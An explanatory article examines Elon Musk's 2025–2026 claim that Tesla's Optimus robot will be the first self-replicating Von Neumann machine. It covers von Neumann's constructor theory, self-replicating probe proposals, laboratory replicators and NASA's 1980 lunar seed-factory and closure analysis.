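# Musk's claim that Optimus will be the first Von Neumann machine

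## What Musk said and what it would take to be true

A Von Neumann machine here means a machine that builds working copies of itself from raw materials. Nobody has built one. On 3 February 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, posted on X that Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus would be the first and would be able to build civilization on other planets. He had posted a shorter version of the claim in November 2025 and has returned to it several times since. His wording keeps changing, and some of the changes affect whether the claim could be true.

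### The exchange on X

Musk was replying to Ryan Dahl, who created the software platform Node.js. SpaceX had just announced its merger with xAI, Musk's AI company, and a plan to eventually launch 1 terawatt (TW) of AI compute a year. (The industry measures AI hardware by the electrical power it draws; a terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts, or GW.) "Terawatts of AI compute launched each year??" Dahl wrote on Monday 2 February. Dahl added that this would be "one of the strangest sci-fi timelines imaginable" if it became real, and asked, "Is this how von Neumann probes start?"

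Musk's whole reply, posted the next day, was "Yes" followed by the claim that "Optimus will be the first Von Neumann machine", one "capable of building civilization by itself on any viable planet". *Elon Musk Says Tesla's Optimus Can Build Civilization On Any Planet* (Shaikh, 2026) reproduces both posts in full. Musk did not give a date or a design, or explain how a robot would turn rock into motors and chips.

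The "Yes" is odd, because Dahl had asked about processors in orbit and Musk went on to talk about a humanoid robot. Shaikh guessed that the link was AI computing in space, which might one day control robots on other planets. He may be right, but Musk did not write that, and "by itself" fits poorly with a robot controlled from a satellite. Musk also did not explain how Optimus would fit into SpaceX's exploration plans, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk reiterates Tesla Optimus’ most sci-fi potential yet*.

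Optimus is a general-purpose robot with two arms, two legs and hands, so that it can work in places and with tools designed for people. Its maker, Tesla, is the world's most valuable carmaker, though Musk is betting that its growth will come from humanoid robots, according to KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*. SpaceX builds reusable rockets and launches 90% of all the mass that reaches orbit, according to the website of Terafab, the chip-making project of Musk's companies. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and runs X, the network where Musk and Dahl were writing. Fortune (2026) reported in March that xAI is a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX. It has since been renamed SpaceXAI, and Musk says it will become SpaceXSI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*.

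Tesla was not part of that merger, so one company owns the robot and another owns the rockets that would carry it. The two companies are in talks, but Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders at the annual meeting on 3 December 2026 that there was no agreement yet, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

### Two meanings of "Von Neumann machine"

Two different kinds of machine are called Von Neumann machines, after the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957). In computing, the term means a computer with the standard stored-program design, which keeps instructions and data in the same memory and has a processor that fetches and carries out the instructions one after another. Von Neumann described this design in 1945, and most computers since then have followed it. An ordinary laptop is a Von Neumann machine in this sense.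 A robot built in the 2020s could not be the first, because such machines have existed for some three quarters of a century.

Musk uses "Von Neumann machine" to mean a machine that copies itself. In the late 1940s, von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to build another machine as complicated as itself, and answered with an abstract logical construction. Other people later applied his theory to spacecraft. Their Von Neumann probe would copy itself from material it finds on arrival and send the copies onward. Press coverage of Musk's posts often confuses the theory with the probe. Shaikh credits von Neumann with the spacecraft, whereas The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026) more accurately credits him with studying the logic of self-replicating systems.

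Arguments about extraterrestrial life have long used probes of this kind. Between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, the physicists Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued that any older civilization would have had time to fill the galaxy with self-replicating machines. Since none are here, they concluded that humanity is alone. Williams (2026), in *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*, retells the argument and its recent revival. The engineering has advanced much less. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) notes that no mechanical tool built so far can grow, as even the simplest bacterium can.

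A Von Neumann probe has to do everything a Von Neumann machine does, and also cross space and launch its copies. Musk uses "probe" and "machine" interchangeably.

### From one robot to a million

Musk posted the earliest version of the claim on a weekend in November 2025, soon after that year's Tesla shareholder meeting: "Optimus will be the Von Neumann probe." Teslarati's *Elon Musk reveals what will make Optimus’ ridiculous production targets feasible* took this as a hint about manufacturing. Musk had talked of a line in Fremont, California, making 1 million robots a year, then a line in Texas making 10 million, and possibly 100 million a year from a site on Mars. Using robots to build robots would be one way to reach those numbers. But this is a much weaker kind of self-copying than von Neumann's. A robot that assembles another robot from delivered parts does the job of an assembly worker.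 To copy itself from raw materials, it would also have to do the work of the entire supply chain, including mining.

Musk's February 2026 post was about Optimus alone. On 21 March he said that Optimus and solar panels together would become the first Von Neumann probe, fully able to replicate itself from raw materials in space. This is a paraphrase from *Elon Musk* (2026), a blog post by Basenor, a company that sells Tesla accessories, so his exact words are uncertain. Even this friendly outlet described the statement as strategic intent and warned readers not to take it as an engineering commitment.

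In June, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, asked on X whether SpaceX should build a Von Neumann probe. He called it "potentially the fastest path to explore the galaxy", though without humans. Musk replied that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would make up the first one, which means many robots rather than one. The News International reported the exchange on 17 June, and Asianet Newsable quoted the same reply.

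Musk gave numbers two months later. On Tuesday 25 August, the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt posted concept pictures of a spaceport that SpaceX plans in Louisiana, and Musk joined the discussion. Musk wrote that about 1 million Optimus units and roughly 1 GW of solar power would make up the first probe, "a system capable of replicating itself entirely from local materials". It could do this "on any sufficiently large planet or moon". Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says 1 Million Optimus Robots, 1 GW of Solar* (2026) was published early on 26 August, so Musk posted that day or the day before. Musk called the system a probe, but his definition doesn't include travel, so something else would have to deliver the million robots.

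*Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia* (Fraga, 2026) reports that by the end of October Musk had conceded that Google co-founder Larry Page might be right that self-replicating probes could explore the galaxy by 2100. This is the closest the series comes to a date, and it can only refer to the start of the exploration. A probe that left in 2026 at the speed of light would be 74 light-years away in 2100, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

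Within ten months, Musk went from describing a robot that replicates to describing a replicating workforce with its own power station. It is hard to tell whether he changed his idea or only how he expressed it. "Optimus" in the February post may have meant the whole product line, as "the tractor" does in "the tractor transformed farming", in which case the August post only adds the quantities. If he meant a single robot, he replaced a claim about one machine with a claim about an industrial system.

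The August version is easier to believe, since a single humanoid robot has no furnace for smelting metal, and it is also easier to test. The line that Tesla plans for Fremont would take a full year to build a million robots. Sharing 1 GW among them would give each robot 1 kW, which would have to cover its own movement and its share of the mining, smelting and manufacturing.

Even so, the August list looks incomplete. It includes robots and solar panels but no mines, smelters or chip plants, and a copy without those could not make the next copy. The most sensible reading is that the million robots are a seed factory, a first set of machines sent from Earth that would build the rest after landing. Musk evidently knows that the rest is needed. In the same conversation, he listed the requirements for a civilization that uses the entire energy output of its star. They included solar cell production,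 AI chip production, "millions" of humanoid robots and a mass driver on the Moon (an electromagnetic track that throws payloads into space without rockets).

### Six conditions

Read together with the later posts, the February claim comes apart into six. It is true only if all of them hold.

1. Optimus, or a system of Optimus robots, copies itself.
2. It makes the copies from local materials.
3. It works without people.
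4. It builds more than copies.
5. It can do so on any viable planet.
6. It is the first machine to do so.

How much a replicator must build to copy "itself" depends on what "itself" includes. If the replicator is one robot, a copy is one more robot. If it is the system of August 2026, a copy is another million robots, another gigawatt of panels and another set of whatever plants produced them. The copy must also be able to make copies, which distinguishes replication from ordinary manufacturing, where a car factory makes cars but doesn't make another car factory. The system must also replace robots as they wear out. If, for example, each Optimus lasted ten years, a system of a million would have to make 100,000 robots a year just to stay the same size.

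The February post did not mention local materials, but the term "Von Neumann machine" implies their use, and in August Musk made the requirement explicit and strict with the word "entirely". Engineers who study replicating systems use "closure" for the share of its needs that a system supplies itself, and "entirely" means closure of 100%. A lunar factory that made 99% of each robot by weight but received the chips from Earth would not meet that requirement. The Musk companies plan to make their chips in a plant on Earth. Fortune's March report describes two types of chip, one of them mainly for Tesla's vehicles, robotaxis and Optimus.

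"By itself" could mean without people or without other machines. The August version adds solar panels, which rules out the second meaning and leaves only independence from people. It doesn't specify how much a person may do from a distance. The claim seems compatible with a person setting the goal and then waiting, but not with a person steering each robot's hands by remote control. Off Earth, the robots could get little help from technicians on site. Fortune (2026) reported in August on SpaceX's plan for manufacturing on the Moon and quoted an expert, Matthews, who said that a human workforce there would be "prohibitively expensive and dangerous".

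Musk has not defined "building civilization", but it requires more than self-replication. A bacterium copies itself from local materials without help, but it builds nothing else. At the low end, building civilization might mean only that the system can make other objects on instruction, such as a power line or a rocket engine, as readily as another robot. At the high end, it means building places where people can live, with air, water and food. In a question in June, Armstrong suggested another possibility, a civilization without humans that would extend "the light of consciousness, just not human consciousness". Musk replied about the robots but did not address that remark.

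"Any viable planet" may be circular, because if a planet counts as viable when Optimus can work there, then Optimus can work on every viable planet by definition. The phrase from August, "any sufficiently large planet or moon", is more specific, but taken literally it is false. Venus is nearly as large as Earth, but its surface is about 460 °C. Jupiter has no solid surface. Sunlight at Neptune's distance is about 900 times weaker than at Earth's, so solar panels rated at 1 GW here would yield about 1 MW on its moon Triton. Solar power is difficult to rely on even on the Moon. Cantrell, another of Fortune's interviewees, expects Optimus robots to make up the lunar workforce, but he pointed out that 14 days of darkness follow every 14 days of light there and concluded that a lunar factory would need nuclear power. A fair version of the condition would probably cover the Moon, Mars and a few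 other bodies, with a power source to suit each.

Another company or a government could build a Von Neumann machine before Tesla does, or Tesla could build one with a robot no longer called Optimus. If excavators, furnaces and chip plants end up doing most of the work, with humanoids maintaining them, the first Von Neumann machine will be a factory in which Optimus is one component. Musk's February post gave no date, so a delay can't refute the claim. It fails only if one of the other conditions proves impossible to meet, or if somebody else meets them all first.

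## How a machine can copy itself, in theory and in the laboratory

Von Neumann showed in theory that a machine can build a complete copy of itself, so Musk's claim can't be dismissed on the grounds that self-copying is impossible in principle. His claim that Optimus will be the first such machine is harder to defend, because people have been building physical devices that copy themselves, under very easy conditions, since the 1950s.

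### The problem von Neumann posed

Machines that make other machines usually make simpler ones. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a car factory is more complicated than a car. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, von Neumann explained why this looks like a law. If one machine can build another, it must somehow contain a complete description of the other machine, as well as the equipment to read the description and build from it. The builder should therefore always be the more complicated of the two, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. But an organism's offspring are as complicated as the organism, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from simple ones.

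Von Neumann made the puzzle precise by imagining a short list of standard parts, with large numbers of each kind floating in a reservoir. He asked whether some of these parts could be put together into a machine that would then collect more of them and build an exact copy of itself. He answered yes, and thought that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a part. Von Neumann discussed the choice in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which his former collaborator Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). If the parts are as capable as whole organisms, the problem disappears, because the parts already do what the theory is supposed to explain. If they are single atoms, the theory has to deal with too much chemistry. Von Neumann chose parts of intermediate size, such as switches,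 girders and simple artificial muscles. He acknowledged that by taking them for granted he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and possibly the more important half.

For Musk's claim to hold, something must also make parts such as switches and girders from rock, because a robot on Mars won't find them ready-made.

### Constructor, copier and controller

Von Neumann found it simpler to have a machine copy itself from a description than by inspection. He considered a machine shop that would search over any object, list its parts and connections, and then build another from the list. Given a copy of itself, the shop could build another shop. But inspection is difficult when the parts connect in every direction, and the shop has to produce a description anyway before it can start building.

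Von Neumann wrote φ(X) for a description of any machine X made of the standard parts. The description gives the consecutive steps for building X, in binary code. The code is stored on a chain of rigid parts that works like a punched tape. A side piece on the chain stands for a one, and a missing side piece stands for a zero. The tape is therefore made of the same floating parts as everything else.

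The machine that uses the tape has these components:

- A, the constructor, reads φ(X) and builds X from the floating parts. It uses up the tape as it works.
- B, the copier, turns one tape into two identical tapes. It doesn't have to interpret them.
- C, the controller, switches A and B on at the right moments, ties finished things together and cuts them loose.

When A + B + C receives a tape describing some machine X, C has B duplicate the tape. C then has A build X, which uses up one of the two tapes. Finally, C attaches the remaining tape to X and releases the pair.

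(A + B + C) + φ(X)
→ (A + B + C) + φ(X) + φ(X)
→ (A + B + C) + X + φ(X)

So far the machine has only built another machine and given it a tape, so nothing has reproduced. But X can be anything made of the standard parts, and A + B + C is made of them, so let X be A + B + C.

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)
→ (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)
→ (A + B + C) and, separately, (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

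The new machine and its tape are identical to the originals, so the new machine can repeat the process. In this version, the parent has lost its tape and cannot reproduce again. Burks pointed out in an editorial note that if B makes three tapes instead of two, parent and offspring can each keep one.

Von Neumann avoided an endless regress by using the tape in two ways. If the tape had to describe the whole machine, including itself, it would have to contain a description of that description, and so on. Instead, A carries out the instructions on the tape, and B copies the tape without interpreting it. φ(A + B + C) needs to describe only the machinery, because the offspring gets its machinery from A and its tape from B. In *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin compare the design to a Lego kit that can read, carry out and copy its own instruction manual, which is also made of Lego.

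Von Neumann argued that the definition is not circular, even though the machine appears in its own instructions, because he specified A, B and C to work for any X before substituting A + B + C for X. The combination can reproduce, although none of the three can do so alone and C can do little more than send signals, tie and cut.

Five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, von Neumann noticed that the tape does roughly the job of a gene, and that B performs the basic act by which living cells multiply. Some of a cell's molecular machinery does read DNA to make proteins, while other machinery copies it regardless of what it codes for. Von Neumann also saw that the comparison is imperfect, because a gene probably holds cues for building an organism rather than a full description.

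B would be trivial in a present-day robot, because any computer can duplicate a file. C would be the software that plans and controls the work. Most of the physical difficulty is in A, which has to start from raw materials for Musk's purposes.

### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann thought that machines below some minimum level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that level, he said, construction "can become explosive", with machines building others more capable than themselves. He guessed that a machine made from one or two dozen simple kinds of part would need millions of parts to cross the threshold, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

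This is a conjecture. He had no rigorous definition of complexity, only the rough idea that a machine is complex if it can do difficult and involved things. But his construction does establish that at least one kind of machine lies above the line.

The threshold also depends on the parts available. A robot that could assemble another Optimus from finished motors, batteries and circuit boards, and load the software, would be above the threshold wherever those parts were supplied. On bare regolith (the layer of dust and broken rock that covers the Moon and other rocky bodies), the same robot would be far below it, because it could perhaps pile up the dust but couldn't turn it into a motor. Adding a million more such robots wouldn't help unless they could build furnaces and the other equipment needed to make the parts.

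### A machine afloat among spare parts

Burks called von Neumann's earliest version of a self-copying machine the kinematic model because it deals with movement. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, asks the reader to picture a machine floating on an infinite lake covered with drifting parts. Von Neumann described eight kinds of parts in lectures to friends in June 1948. Four handle signals: one fires if either of two inputs is on, another if both are on, a third if one is on and the other off, and the fourth produces signals. The other four are a girder, a muscle that contracts to nothing when stimulated, an organ that welds and an organ that cuts.

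The machine waits for a part to bump into it, then catches the part and tests it. A part that passes on a signal is a signal organ, one that contracts is a muscle, and one that does nothing may be a girder. To join two girders, the machine could use one muscle to draw their ends together and another to bring in the tip of a welding organ. The organ would then weld the ends, and the muscles would relax.

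Von Neumann left out fuel and energy, intending to deal with them later, perhaps by adding a battery to the list of parts, but he never did. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), nobody had built the full kinematic machine or even finished its design. Taylor and Dorin point out that the basic design also has no means of maintaining itself, so damage from outside would easily stop it. A real replicator needs both energy and self-maintenance, because every copy takes energy to make and the machine has to finish it before wearing out.

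Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that it is "meaningless" to call a machine good or bad, fast or slow, without saying where it has to work. The lake he imagined is about as easy an environment as one can imagine, because the parts are ready-made, never run out and drift to the machine.

### A grid with 29 states

The lake was also hard to treat mathematically. Burks thought its moving parts were too far from real physics to interest engineers and too far from logic to help logicians. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam suggested replacing the lake with a grid of squares, now called a cellular automaton, and von Neumann worked on this version in 1952 and 1953.

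Each square is in one of 29 states. At each time step, a fixed rule sets every square's next state from its present state and the states of its four neighbours. One state is blank. Another 20 belong to working components. Sixteen of these are for eight kinds of one-way channel, each either carrying a pulse or idle, and the other four are for a junction. A blank square passes through the remaining eight states as it turns into a component.

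A machine on this grid is a pattern of squares that don't move. It builds by extending an arm into blank squares and sending pulses along it. The pulse sequence 1010, for example, turns a blank square into a channel that points downwards. When the arm has set every square in a region, the machine withdraws the arm and sends in a pulse to start the new machine. The tape is a long row of squares that the machine can read and rewrite.

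Von Neumann left the design unfinished, and Burks completed it. One early estimate put the machine and its tape at about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the time. Umberto Pesavento published the first computer implementation in 1995, using slightly altered rules. The machine's body occupies 6,329 squares, and the tape that describes it occupies 145,315, about 23 times as many. Reproducing once takes about 63 billion steps. Desktop computers have been able to run the whole process since 2008.

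A working Von Neumann machine already exists in a simulated world where blank space is the only raw material and building takes no energy.

### Why "building civilization" takes more than self-copying

The machine on the grid is a universal constructor, meaning that it can build any object in a certain class, including itself, if it receives a description of that object. Burks explains that this class consists of machines whose components are all idle when construction finishes. He also explains that some patterns of squares are impossible for any machine to construct, and can exist only if they were there at the beginning or very soon after it.

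A machine that only has to copy itself needs much less than universality, which a remark quoted by Freitas and Merkle calls "absurdly overkill" for that task. Taylor and Dorin call a machine that can copy itself and also manufacture other things a "maker-replicator", and credit von Neumann with introducing the idea.

His construction needs only a small change to do this. Let F be some other object, such as a pump, and put it on the tape along with the machine:

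(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + F)
→ a new A + B + C, an F, and a tape describing both

The machine now produces a pump every time it reproduces. Changing the F part of the tape makes the next generation produce something else but leaves the copying machinery the same. A random error in F also passes to later generations without disrupting reproduction, and von Neumann regarded this as a primitive form of heritable mutation. An error in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile.

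"Building civilization" is a claim about F, which has to include whatever a settlement needs. A machine that could only copy itself would produce more robots but nothing else for the settlement. A system that imported its processors would not be a strict replicator, but it might still build much of a civilization.

A humanoid robot is arguably a good basis for a universal constructor, because people are roughly the shape of Optimus, and people with tools have built everything that civilization contains, including the tools. But they did it over thousands of years, in very large numbers, on a planet that had food and air for them. Their bodies also repair themselves. In the discussion after his 1948 lecture, von Neumann remarked that injured tissue tends to restore itself and that industrial materials hardly do, though he thought this was a limit of the technology of the time, not a limit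 in principle. Human history supports the idea that human-shaped workers and an enormous stock of other equipment can together be a universal constructor. In von Neumann's terms, Optimus would be one component of A.

### How the replicator got into a spacecraft

Von Neumann devised his self-copying machines to answer questions about logic, computers and living things. Freitas and Merkle found no evidence that he ever described one in connection with interstellar exploration or communication. They consider "von Neumann probe" a misnomer and prefer "self-replicating probe". Other people proposed the spacecraft that some press articles credit to him. The standard computer design is also called a von Neumann machine, though Gershenfeld notes in *Self-Reproducing Ideas* that von Neumann himself never called it the von Neumann architecture.

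The British scientist J. D. Bernal proposed a self-reproducing spacecraft in 1929, before von Neumann developed his theory, according to Taylor and Dorin in *More Recent Developments*. After von Neumann, proposals for machines that replicate from raw materials were at first about Earth. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed an "artificial living plant", a machine that would take materials from air, water and soil, refine them, make parts and assemble a duplicate of itself, using energy from sunlight. He wanted to start on seashores and perhaps move on to deserts, the ocean surface and Antarctica, harvesting the machines for useful materials. Moore thought that with enough effort the project might take five to ten years and $50–70 million, or several decades and hundreds of millions if it went less smoothly. He expected the chemical engineering to be the hardest part.

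Moore's plan, which Taylor and Dorin recount in detail, is closer to what Musk described in August 2026 than anything von Neumann wrote. Both plans rely on sunlight and local materials, and both are meant to grow without limit. Seventy years later, nobody has built Moore's plant, even though Earth has air, liquid water and repair crews. His estimates are therefore a reason to be cautious about similar proposals.

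In the early 1960s the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested exploring the stars with automatic probes, which would not replicate. In 1974 the computer scientist Michael Arbib imagined machines that would copy themselves each time they had travelled a fixed distance, so that they could spread outward in a sphere without thinning out. He also wondered what would happen if they mutated. The physicist Gregory Matloff, interviewed in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*, also dates the link between von Neumann's theory and space exploration to the 1970s, when the British Interplanetary Society was designing Daedalus, an uncrewed fusion-powered starship.

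Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, turned the idea into an engineering sketch by adding to the Daedalus design what it would need to reproduce. He listed 86 kinds of device, used figures for American manufacturing to estimate the quantities of 84 chemical elements they would require, and compared these with what Jupiter-like planets and their moons might supply. The probe would reproduce indirectly, by delivering a seed factory that would grow into a large factory. The large factory would then build new probes, each carrying a seed.

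The seed alone weighed 443 tons and drew 412 MW. It contained mining robots, chemical and metallurgical processors, fabricators, assembly and warehouse robots, inspectors, repair machines, power plants, and a computer that kept the self-description in six redundant stores. Freitas and Merkle give its doubling time as 53.7 years. At that rate it would need about 425 years to grow to the 107,000 tons of a finished probe, which would also have to carry some ten million tons of fusion fuel. Freitas estimated that a full generation would take about 1,000 years, assuming that space and manufacturing technology first improved roughly tenfold.

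The exact figures aren't very reliable, because they come from one sketch that used 1970s data. The parts list is more informative. Freitas started from what a replicator has to do and arrived at a factory with more than a dozen specialised systems, whereas Musk's August list has robots and solar panels.

Frank Tipler made the probe famous soon afterwards. Freitas had treated it mainly as an engineering problem, but Tipler used it to argue that humanity is alone, a conclusion Carl Sagan and William Newman disputed. Tipler called the craft "von Neumann probes" and later acknowledged earlier work that he had failed to mention. His reasoning depended on universal construction as well as replication. He argued that once a probe arrives, whoever controls it can use the resources of the whole planetary system, and that the probe can't become obsolete because its owners can radio it designs for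 newer devices to build there. This argument is the closest precedent in the literature for "building civilization by itself".

### What laboratories have copied

In 1957 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose, working with his son Roger, described the first physical self-copying device, a set of wooden blocks that slide along a narrow channel. The blocks come in two shapes, A and B (these letters are unrelated to von Neumann's). Shaking the channel makes loose blocks collide, but they never link up by themselves. If someone adds a linked pair, A-B, it tilts the blocks that hit it so that they hook together as more A-B pairs. A B-A pair produces only B-A pairs, so the offspring inherit the parent's arrangement.

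Taylor and Dorin describe these blocks and Penrose's later models, in which longer chains reproduced. Two joined blocks are enough to make a copy, but the copying depends on ready-made blocks with carved shapes and on a person who supplies the energy by shaking the channel. The pair also can't build anything else, so it would be naive to compare its two parts with the millions that von Neumann guessed were needed.

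The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything that a self-replicating system's environment has to supply, which may include energy, tools, information and prefabricated parts. The simpler the frame, the more the replicator does for itself. Zuse spent several years on an automatic assembly machine, meant as a first step towards a self-reproducing workshop, and gave up in 1974, apparently without getting it to work.

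Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, built a more elaborate replicator in 1958 from a model railway. A two-car train stood on a siding. As single cars passed on the main track, the train detected the kinds it needed, switched the points and assembled another two-car train on the next siding. The environment supplied the track, the power and the cars. Every front car already carried its own instructions, so the train never had to copy them. Jacobson conceded that his models were "simple assemblies of complex parts", and that living things are the reverse.

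Researchers attempted the same task with robots in the early 2000s. At Johns Hopkins University, Gregory Chirikjian and colleagues built a small wheeled or tracked robot out of Lego components. In 2003 they reported that it could find a few prefabricated modules laid out in a prepared arena and join them into a working copy of itself without a human operator. This was real self-assembly, but nearly all the manufacturing had been done beforehand. The modules already contained the motors and the controller, so the robot only had to find, move and dock them.

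In 2005, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University described in *Nature* robots made of identical cubes, about 10 cm on a side, stacked into towers. Each cube was cut diagonally into two halves that could swivel, and had electromagnets on its faces to grip its neighbours. A tower of four bent over, picked up fresh cubes from fixed feeding points and stacked them into a second tower of four. Towards the end, the unfinished copy helped build itself. The process took about two and a half minutes. The experimenters supplied the cubes and the power, and every cube held the complete replication program, as Jacobson's cars had held theirs.

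In the same year, Saul Griffith and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a system that resembles von Neumann's lake more closely. Small electronic tiles drifted at random on a cushion of air, and a string of five tiles copied its own sequence by latching on to suitable tiles as they came past. The parts no longer had to arrive at fixed places, though each tile contained the electronics that controlled when it latched and let go.

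Taylor and Dorin conclude that systems of this kind mostly produce exact copies, need specialised surroundings, and are a long way from any significant evolution. A more basic limitation, for Musk's claim, is that these systems start with parts that a supply chain has already made.

RepRap printers can make parts, which the Cornell cubes had to be given, but can't assemble them. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project in 2005 to design a 3D printer that could print as much of another printer as possible. In 2008 one of the machines finished printing the plastic parts for a second, which promptly printed a part for a third. These printers made roughly half of their own parts by number, not counting nuts and bolts. People bought the motors, electronics and metal rods and put the machine together. The printers also start from refined plastic filament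 rather than raw materials.

The replicators that have attracted the most attention since then are xenobots, small clumps of living cells from frog embryos, which Sam Kriegman, Josh Bongard, Michael Levin and Douglas Blackiston reported on in 2021. Each clump has about 3,000 cells and swims by means of tiny beating hairs. In a dish strewn with loose frog cells, swimming clumps swept the loose cells into piles, and within days the larger piles developed into new clumps that could do the same. The process usually died out after a generation or two. A computer search found a better shape for the parents, a C like Pac-Man with an open mouth, which kept the process going longer, though the offspring were plain balls and did not inherit the C.

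Xenobots are weak evidence about robots because the loose cells already have their own metabolism and DNA, and either have beating hairs or can grow them. Von Neumann foresaw this case in 1949, when he said that anyone who picks parts resembling whole living organisms has "killed the problem".

Recent work on modular robots has aimed at growth and at building larger structures. In 2022, Amira Abdel-Rahman, Neil Gershenfeld and colleagues at MIT proposed that robots assembled from small standard blocks should use the same blocks to build structures and, when the job required it, more robots or bigger ones. They demonstrated parts of the scheme in hardware and said that a fully autonomous system was still years away. In 2025, Lipson's group, by then at Columbia University, published a study of what it calls robot metabolism. Its robots consist of magnetic bars that can lengthen and shorten.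 The bars join into flat shapes, fold up into a tetrahedron and absorb more bars. One tetrahedron picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. The robots can also replace lost pieces by taking them from their surroundings or from other robots, but they can't make new bars. The study is more about growth than copying.

Since Penrose, robots have come to handle much more complicated parts with much less help, and the best printers now make many of their own parts. But nobody has built the system Moore asked for in 1956, which would combine both abilities and also refine its own materials. Nearly every laboratory demonstration lacks closure in parts and materials.

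### Which "first" is still open

If a Von Neumann machine were any object that causes finished parts to form another object like itself, Optimus could not be the first. Penrose's blocks met that definition in 1957, and the Cornell tower, a robot made of four cubes, assembled a copy of itself from modules more than twenty years ago. A complete universal constructor already runs in simulation. An Optimus that assembled another Optimus on a Tesla production line would be an impressive industrial robot, because its parts are far more intricate and numerous than four cubes. But like the Cornell tower, it would be building its copy from finished parts that others supplied.

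No laboratory has come close to building a physical machine, not made of living cells, that can turn raw materials into a working copy of itself, which can then do the same. As worded, Musk's claim also requires universal construction, and no laboratory system has come close to that either.

Human industry as a whole already meets most of that description, if people count as components, because it mines its own ore and makes its own machine tools, chip plants and robots. In 1957 Zuse posed the practical question of what the simplest workshop is from which a complete industrial plant could grow. Musk's companies could still be first only by shrinking industry to something rockets can carry and running it without people.

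## Making every part from local material

Musk wrote in August 2026 that his system would copy itself "entirely from local materials". Engineers have been working on this problem since 1980, mostly for the Moon, and nobody has produced a complete design that solves it. The factories they have designed could make most of their own mass from lunar soil, but small, light, complicated parts are hard to make, above all computer chips.

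### What closure measures

For the best-known study, NASA brought researchers together in Santa Clara, California, for ten weeks in the summer of 1980. One team designed a lunar factory that could build another lunar factory. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the study's proceedings, divides closure into matter, energy and information. A system has matter closure if it can mine, refine and shape everything it is made of. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can control all the work. A factory that people steer from Earth lacks information closure, even if it makes all its own parts.

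A factory has parts closure if it could make every part of every machine in it. Freitas and Zachary (1981) add that it must also make enough of each part, and make them fast enough. A workshop that makes one good ball bearing a week would need more than 190 years to make the bearings for a factory that contains 10,000 of them.

Making a missing part can require other parts that the factory can't yet make. If it can't make bearings, for example, it needs a bearing grinder, which has parts of its own. Suppose each part on the list requires, on average, *k* parts that weren't on it. Those require *k*² more, and so on, so the list grows to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … times its original length. If *k* is 1 or more, the list never stops growing. Otherwise it stops at 1/(1 − *k*) times the original, which is 2 times for *k* = 0.5 and 100 times for *k* = 0.99.

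Industry on Earth makes all its own machines, so a finite set of machines can be self-sufficient. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledged that the smallest such set was unknown, and it still is.

### Where the system ends

A closure figure means little without a definition of what belongs to the system. The NASA team imagined a robot that copies itself by inserting a fuse into a robot that lacks one. This robot has complete closure if robots without fuses count as raw material. Similarly, however many cars there are, they can build an assembly line only together with the rest of the economy.

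For Optimus, closure is close to zero whether the system is one robot or the million robots and solar panels in Musk's August post. Closure rises only as the system expands to include mines, refineries, machine tools and finally chip plants, which the system must then copy too.

### NASA's lunar factory

A self-copying factory was attractive because it would be fast. Freitas and Merkle describe a calculation, from the background to the study, of how long it would take to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. An ordinary factory that started from a 100-ton payload would need 6,000 years, and a self-replicating one less than 20.

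The NASA team's seed factory also weighed about 100 tons. It would land in one piece, unpack itself over a year and form a disc 120 metres across. These are the team's estimates of what it would contain, converted to tonnes:

| Subsystem | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Canopy of solar cells | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
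| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Fixed assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 |
| Navigation beacons, warehouse and transport vehicles | 3 |
| Total | 63–146 |

Five paving robots would melt the soil into basalt slabs for a floor. Mining robots, which resemble front loaders, would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and bring in the soil. The chemical plants would separate its minerals and dissolve them in hydrofluoric acid to recover the elements. Other machines would cast parts from iron, aluminium and basalt, finish them with lasers and assemble them. The assembly and repair robots, whose work is closest to a humanoid's, would weigh only about 4–5 tonnes in total.

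The team chose the factory's replication time of one year, much as it chose 100 tons, rather than deriving it. It then estimated how big each subsystem would have to be for the factory to produce 100 tons of its own components a year. The total estimates fell on either side of 100 tons, so the team called the design tentatively feasible, but warned that the numbers were crude. The lower total leaves out electronics production, which is listed in brackets at 3 tonnes.

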